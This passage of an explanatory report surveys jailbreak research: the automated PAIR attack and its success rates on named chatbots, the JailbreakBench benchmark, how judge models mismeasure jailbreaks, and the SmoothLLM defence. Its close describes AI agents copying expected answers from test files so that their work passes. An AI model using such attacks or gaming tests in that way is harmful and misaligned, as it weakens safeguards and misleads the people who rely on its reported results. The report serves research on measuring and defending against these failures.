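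One mistake can make later steps look right. Suppose a model solving an equation writes 5x = 9x − 20, where the last number should be 21, and then concludes that x = 5. The conclusion follows from the line above, so a checker that takes that line as correct will approve it.

The group's method, ARES, relies on each earlier step only to the extent that it passed the check. A language model estimates the probability that a step follows from the claims before it. If the probability is 0.8, ARES keeps that step as a premise in about 80% of its random trials and leaves it out of the rest. It then judges the next step in each trial and averages the results. The sample-size formula is the same as for soft stability, except that ln(2m/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) so that the guarantee covers all m steps at once. With ε and δ both 0.1, ten steps need 265 samples. In practice the method needed at most about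 a third of the theoretical number, because it can reuse answers when the same premises recur.

Weiqiu You and colleagues built artificial logic puzzles in which they removed a rule and tracked the resulting errors. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ARES scored 0.903, compared with 0.628 when the same model judged the whole chain at once. ARES stayed at 0.89 or above for chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

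The advantage was much smaller on more natural material. ARES performed best in five of eight combinations of dataset and model, by You and colleagues' count. One of those five was nearly a tie, with the simple judge scoring 0.643 and ARES 0.640 on a set of mathematical derivations. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B, ARES led only on the artificial puzzles. The researchers suggest that errors seldom propagate far in natural datasets, and that annotators don't always mark them when they do.

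ARES's certificate guarantees only that the estimated score is close to what unlimited sampling would give. If the language model misjudges which claims follow from which, taking more samples will not correct the error. Weiqiu You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES depends on the quality of this model, but say that users can swap in a better one. They also recommend human oversight in fields such as medicine and law.

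### Use outside the group

Most of the visible use of these methods is by the people who made them. The main comparison with Xue's smoothing method is in the paper on soft stability, which Xue co-wrote and which describes smoothing as the only other algorithm for certifying stability. Wong's CV names several companies that used the jailbreak tools but none that used the explanation methods, though it dates from May 2025, too early to show much, if any, use of that year's papers. The paper on reasoning chains does cite one medical application of stability certificates, by Achara and colleagues, who study whether models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans rely on demographic shortcuts.

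## PAIR and JailbreakBench

Companies and other laboratories seem to have adopted the group's jailbreak tools much more than its explanation methods. PAIR writes jailbreak prompts automatically, and JailbreakBench measures how often such prompts work. Measuring this has proved harder than generating the prompts, because researchers disagree about what counts as a success.

### How PAIR works

Before PAIR, people found jailbreaks in two main ways. They wrote prompts by hand, which takes time and imagination, or used a program to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The best-known such program is GCG, which Zico Kolter helped create. It needs access to the model's internal workings and hundreds of thousands of queries, and the strings it finds are usually meaningless to humans.

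Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It uses one language model to write jailbreak prompts for another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge (here another model) decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model sees the reply and the verdict and tries again. PAIR only has to send prompts and read replies, so it also works on commercial chatbots. In the standard setting it runs 30 separate conversations, each with a first prompt and up to two revisions, so it uses at most 90 queries per request.

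On Vicuna, an open chatbot, finding a jailbreak took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. These are the results for 100 harmful requests, from the July 2024 version of the paper:

| Target model | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
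| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | None succeeded |

The average number of queries is below the twenty in the paper's title for only two models, and the Claude Instant average is based on three successes. Still, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request on Vicuna and succeeded less often than PAIR (56%).

All seven models are now out of date. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US crimes, PAIR was still the most effective attack on Gemini models under all four judges used to score the replies. But an attack that never revises its prompts did almost as well, so PAIR's revisions may have added little there.

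MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, has published some evidence about more recent models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried known attacks on eight models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11% without an attack to 19% with one. It rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies that the average rise for the five larger ones was roughly zero. MLCommons keeps the names of its attacks secret, so PAIR may or may not be among them.

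Maple and colleagues sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates that the inventors of an attack had published. One likely reason is that newer models resist old attacks better. Another is that some researchers count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only replies that fulfil the harmful request.

### What JailbreakBench standardises

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) fixes the requests, the test conditions and the judge to make such results comparable. Six of the twelve authors were at Penn, and the others were at ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI. Chao and Robey share first authorship with Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH and Maksym Andriushchenko of EPFL.

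JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from earlier collections. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for help running a fake charity is a question about businesses that have misused donations.

The harmless requests help identify models that look safe because they refuse too much. Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama 2 more than 60%. Some of the requests are borderline, but a rate that high suggests that Llama 2 resisted PAIR partly because it refuses too many requests, including legitimate ones. The team flags a new model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, which seems far too lenient.

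JailbreakBench also stores the prompts that each attack produced, along with the replies, the verdicts and the number of queries. Someone with a new defence can test it on the same prompts without running the attack again. This makes working jailbreaks public, but Chao and colleagues argue that the code for most attacks was public already, that search engines can find most of the information requested, and that developers can make models safer by training them on the prompts. Chao and colleagues shared the prompts with leading AI companies before releasing them.

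MLCommons made the opposite choice and lets only approved reviewers see its attack prompts and the details of its judge. If the test were public, a developer could train on it until the score improved, even if the model were no safer against other prompts. Restricting access makes sense for a benchmark that companies may use to choose between products, though everyone else has to trust the published results.

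The test conditions include each model's system prompt and a limit on the length of its replies. Models in the tests always choose the most likely next word, so the same prompt should get the same reply. But running a model through a cloud service rather than locally can change the success rate by one to three percentage points.

A public leaderboard lists attacks and defences with their success rates, the number of queries and links to the prompts. In the first results, an attack from the EPFL members of the team succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 and 78% of those to GPT-4, compared with 0% and 34% for PAIR. The EPFL attack combines a hand-written template with a random search.

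The team planned regular updates and hoped that other researchers would submit most of the new material. The code last changed around mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *JailbreakBench* entry, but the entry dates from around August 2025, so later changes would not appear in it. The repository had 394 stars, slightly more than convex_adversarial. The four models in the 2024 version (Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are all old, so its results are of little use for comparing today's chatbots.

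### How the judge changes the result

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates on 300 prompts and responses. Attacks had produced 200 of these, and the other 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the 200 and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The team treated the majority view as correct:

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless responses flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
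|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

JailbreakBench uses Llama 3 70B to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. The model was about as accurate as GPT-4 at this task, and researchers can download it and keep using the same version, whereas OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time.

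Suppose an attack produces 100 responses, and experts would call 50 of them jailbreaks. With the error rates in the table, Llama 3 70B finds about 47 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 6 of the others, which gives an attack success rate of 53%. Llama Guard finds about 20 and wrongly flags 4 or 5, which gives 24%. The phrase rule gives 78%. A reader who saw only these rates might conclude that one attack was three times as strong as another, even though all three rates describe the same responses.

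Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

expected measured rate = (share of jailbreaks caught × true rate) + (share of other responses flagged × (1 − true rate))

A judge's error rates can differ between models, which can distort its ranking of them. If it made the same errors on every model, the ranking would usually still be correct. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Its measured rates are 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of error on each. This has some basis in practice, as earlier researchers found that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

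The choice of judge may also have affected PAIR's measured success rates. The PAIR paper and JailbreakBench used the same 100 requests, the same attacker model and the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The PAIR paper used Llama Guard as the judge and reported success rates of 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. JailbreakBench used Llama 3 70B and reported 71% and 34%. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because PAIR can produce different prompts each time it runs.

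Three studies from 2026 suggest that judges are still unreliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* compares judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the jailbreaks, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a jailbreak. Of three general language models acting as judges, the best caught 65% and the worst 6%. Adding harmless text around a harmful response, without changing the response itself, reversed these models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

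Automatic judges also missed many successful attacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). A human annotator labeled 494 of 618 responses as successful attacks, compared with 402 labeled automatically. The judge's verdicts had been split or missing for most of these responses, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. Maple and colleagues found that their judge tended to make the opposite error, too often calling safe responses unsafe.

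The most direct test of JailbreakBench's method for detecting jailbreaks is *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which compares it with five others. In one set of 330 responses, people had found 73 jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's method flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real jailbreaks. It would have reported a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%. These rates are fairly close only because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, which may not happen with another attack or model.

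Mu ran JailbreakBench's instructions on a newer Qwen model instead of Llama 3 70B, so the result doesn't apply directly to the released judge. But most of the other methods used the same Qwen model, and some did better. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 95% of the 330 responses, compared with 85.5% for JailbreakBench's instructions.

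Chao and colleagues accept that judging a jailbreak is subjective, so they test judges against human labels, publish those labels so that others can test new judges, and will replace their own judge if a consistently better one appears. They also prefer a judge with few false alarms, even if it understates how well every attack works. The policy is sensible, and Mu's results are a good reason to reconsider the current judge.

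### How many tries an attack gets

An attack's success rate also depends on how many responses the researcher collects. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because one published comparison gave a new attack 392 responses per request and gave GCG only one. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better. They also found that an attacker may not need a clever prompt. When they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. However, some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

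One remedy is to report both the average and the maximum score over several responses to the same prompt. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) does this with ten responses per prompt. A prompt that gets one fully harmful response and nine refusals has an average of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. The average suggests how far the prompt weakens the model's safeguards, while the maximum shows what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly.

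JailbreakBench collects one fixed reply to each finished prompt, but it doesn't limit how many queries an attack makes while searching for that prompt. PAIR averaged 51 queries per request on GPT-4, and the random-search attack about 1,000. The benchmark publishes these counts, so readers can at least consider them.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The PAIR paper used Llama Guard both to decide when to stop the search and to score the result, so one false positive among as many as 90 replies counted as a success. JailbreakBench reduces this problem by scoring replies with Llama 3 70B, which attacks may not use during the search. A false positive from the attack's own judge then counts only if Llama 3 70B makes the same mistake.

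### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas, applies smoothing to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and gives them all to the model. If most of the copies fail to jailbreak the model, SmoothLLM returns one of the safe replies.

Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, changing 10% of the characters in each copy. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 4%, but PAIR's only from 69% to 55%. This is probably because GCG depends on an exact string of characters, while PAIR writes ordinary sentences that remain readable with a few typos. SmoothLLM worked better against PAIR on GPT-3.5, where it cut the success rate from 71% to 5%. On GPT-4, the rate fell from 34% to 19%.

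A cruder defence, which replaces about one word in twenty with a synonym, cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 22%. It was less effective than SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so neither defence was better on every model.

All these tests reused prompts that the attacks had generated for undefended models. Someone who knew about SmoothLLM could design prompts to survive the random changes, so Chao and colleagues treat the measured rates as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

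### Use by companies and other laboratories

In his CV, Wong cites reports from three companies and says that Meta used PAIR while developing Llama 3, Anthropic used it to test Claude models for its "Sleeper Agents" paper, and Google used JailbreakBench to test Gemini 1.5. Each entry is a single line and doesn't describe how the company used the tool or how much it mattered. The "Sleeper Agents" entry also calls the paper a Google report, though its heading correctly names Anthropic.

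Chao and colleagues also report that the Gemini 1.5 work used their requests within two months of the benchmark's first release. They list nine other early papers that used some part of the benchmark. Most used the requests, including a study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse. Two used the stored prompts, and one used the instructions for the judge. Researchers therefore seem to treat JailbreakBench as a set of separate parts, and those who use only the requests don't get the comparability that the fixed judge and settings were meant to provide.

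By 2026 researchers were also using PAIR and JailbreakBench to study measurement methods. Both datasets in Mu's comparison include responses to PAIR, and one takes some of its questions from JailbreakBench. The responses would remain useful even if PAIR stopped working against the newest models, because a judge has to recognise a harmful response whichever model wrote it.

### Looking for failures that nobody listed

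JailbreakBench can find failures only on the 100 requests in its list. Davis Brown's task elicitation is meant to remove that limit by building new tests for each model. It also covers failures that occur without a jailbreak, when the user isn't trying to trick the model. But tests built for one model are less suited to a leaderboard, which should use the same questions for every model.

Adam Stein studies the steps AI agents take to reach an answer. JailbreakBench's judge evaluates one prompt and one reply, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files and running programs. An agent asked to fix a faulty program might find the expected answers in a test file and copy them into its code. The program would then pass the test, and a judge that evaluates only the result would count it as a success. Stein's project searches the record of the agent's steps, the only place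 the copying shows up. The project has found enough cheating that some published scores on popular tests of agents may overstate what the agents can do.
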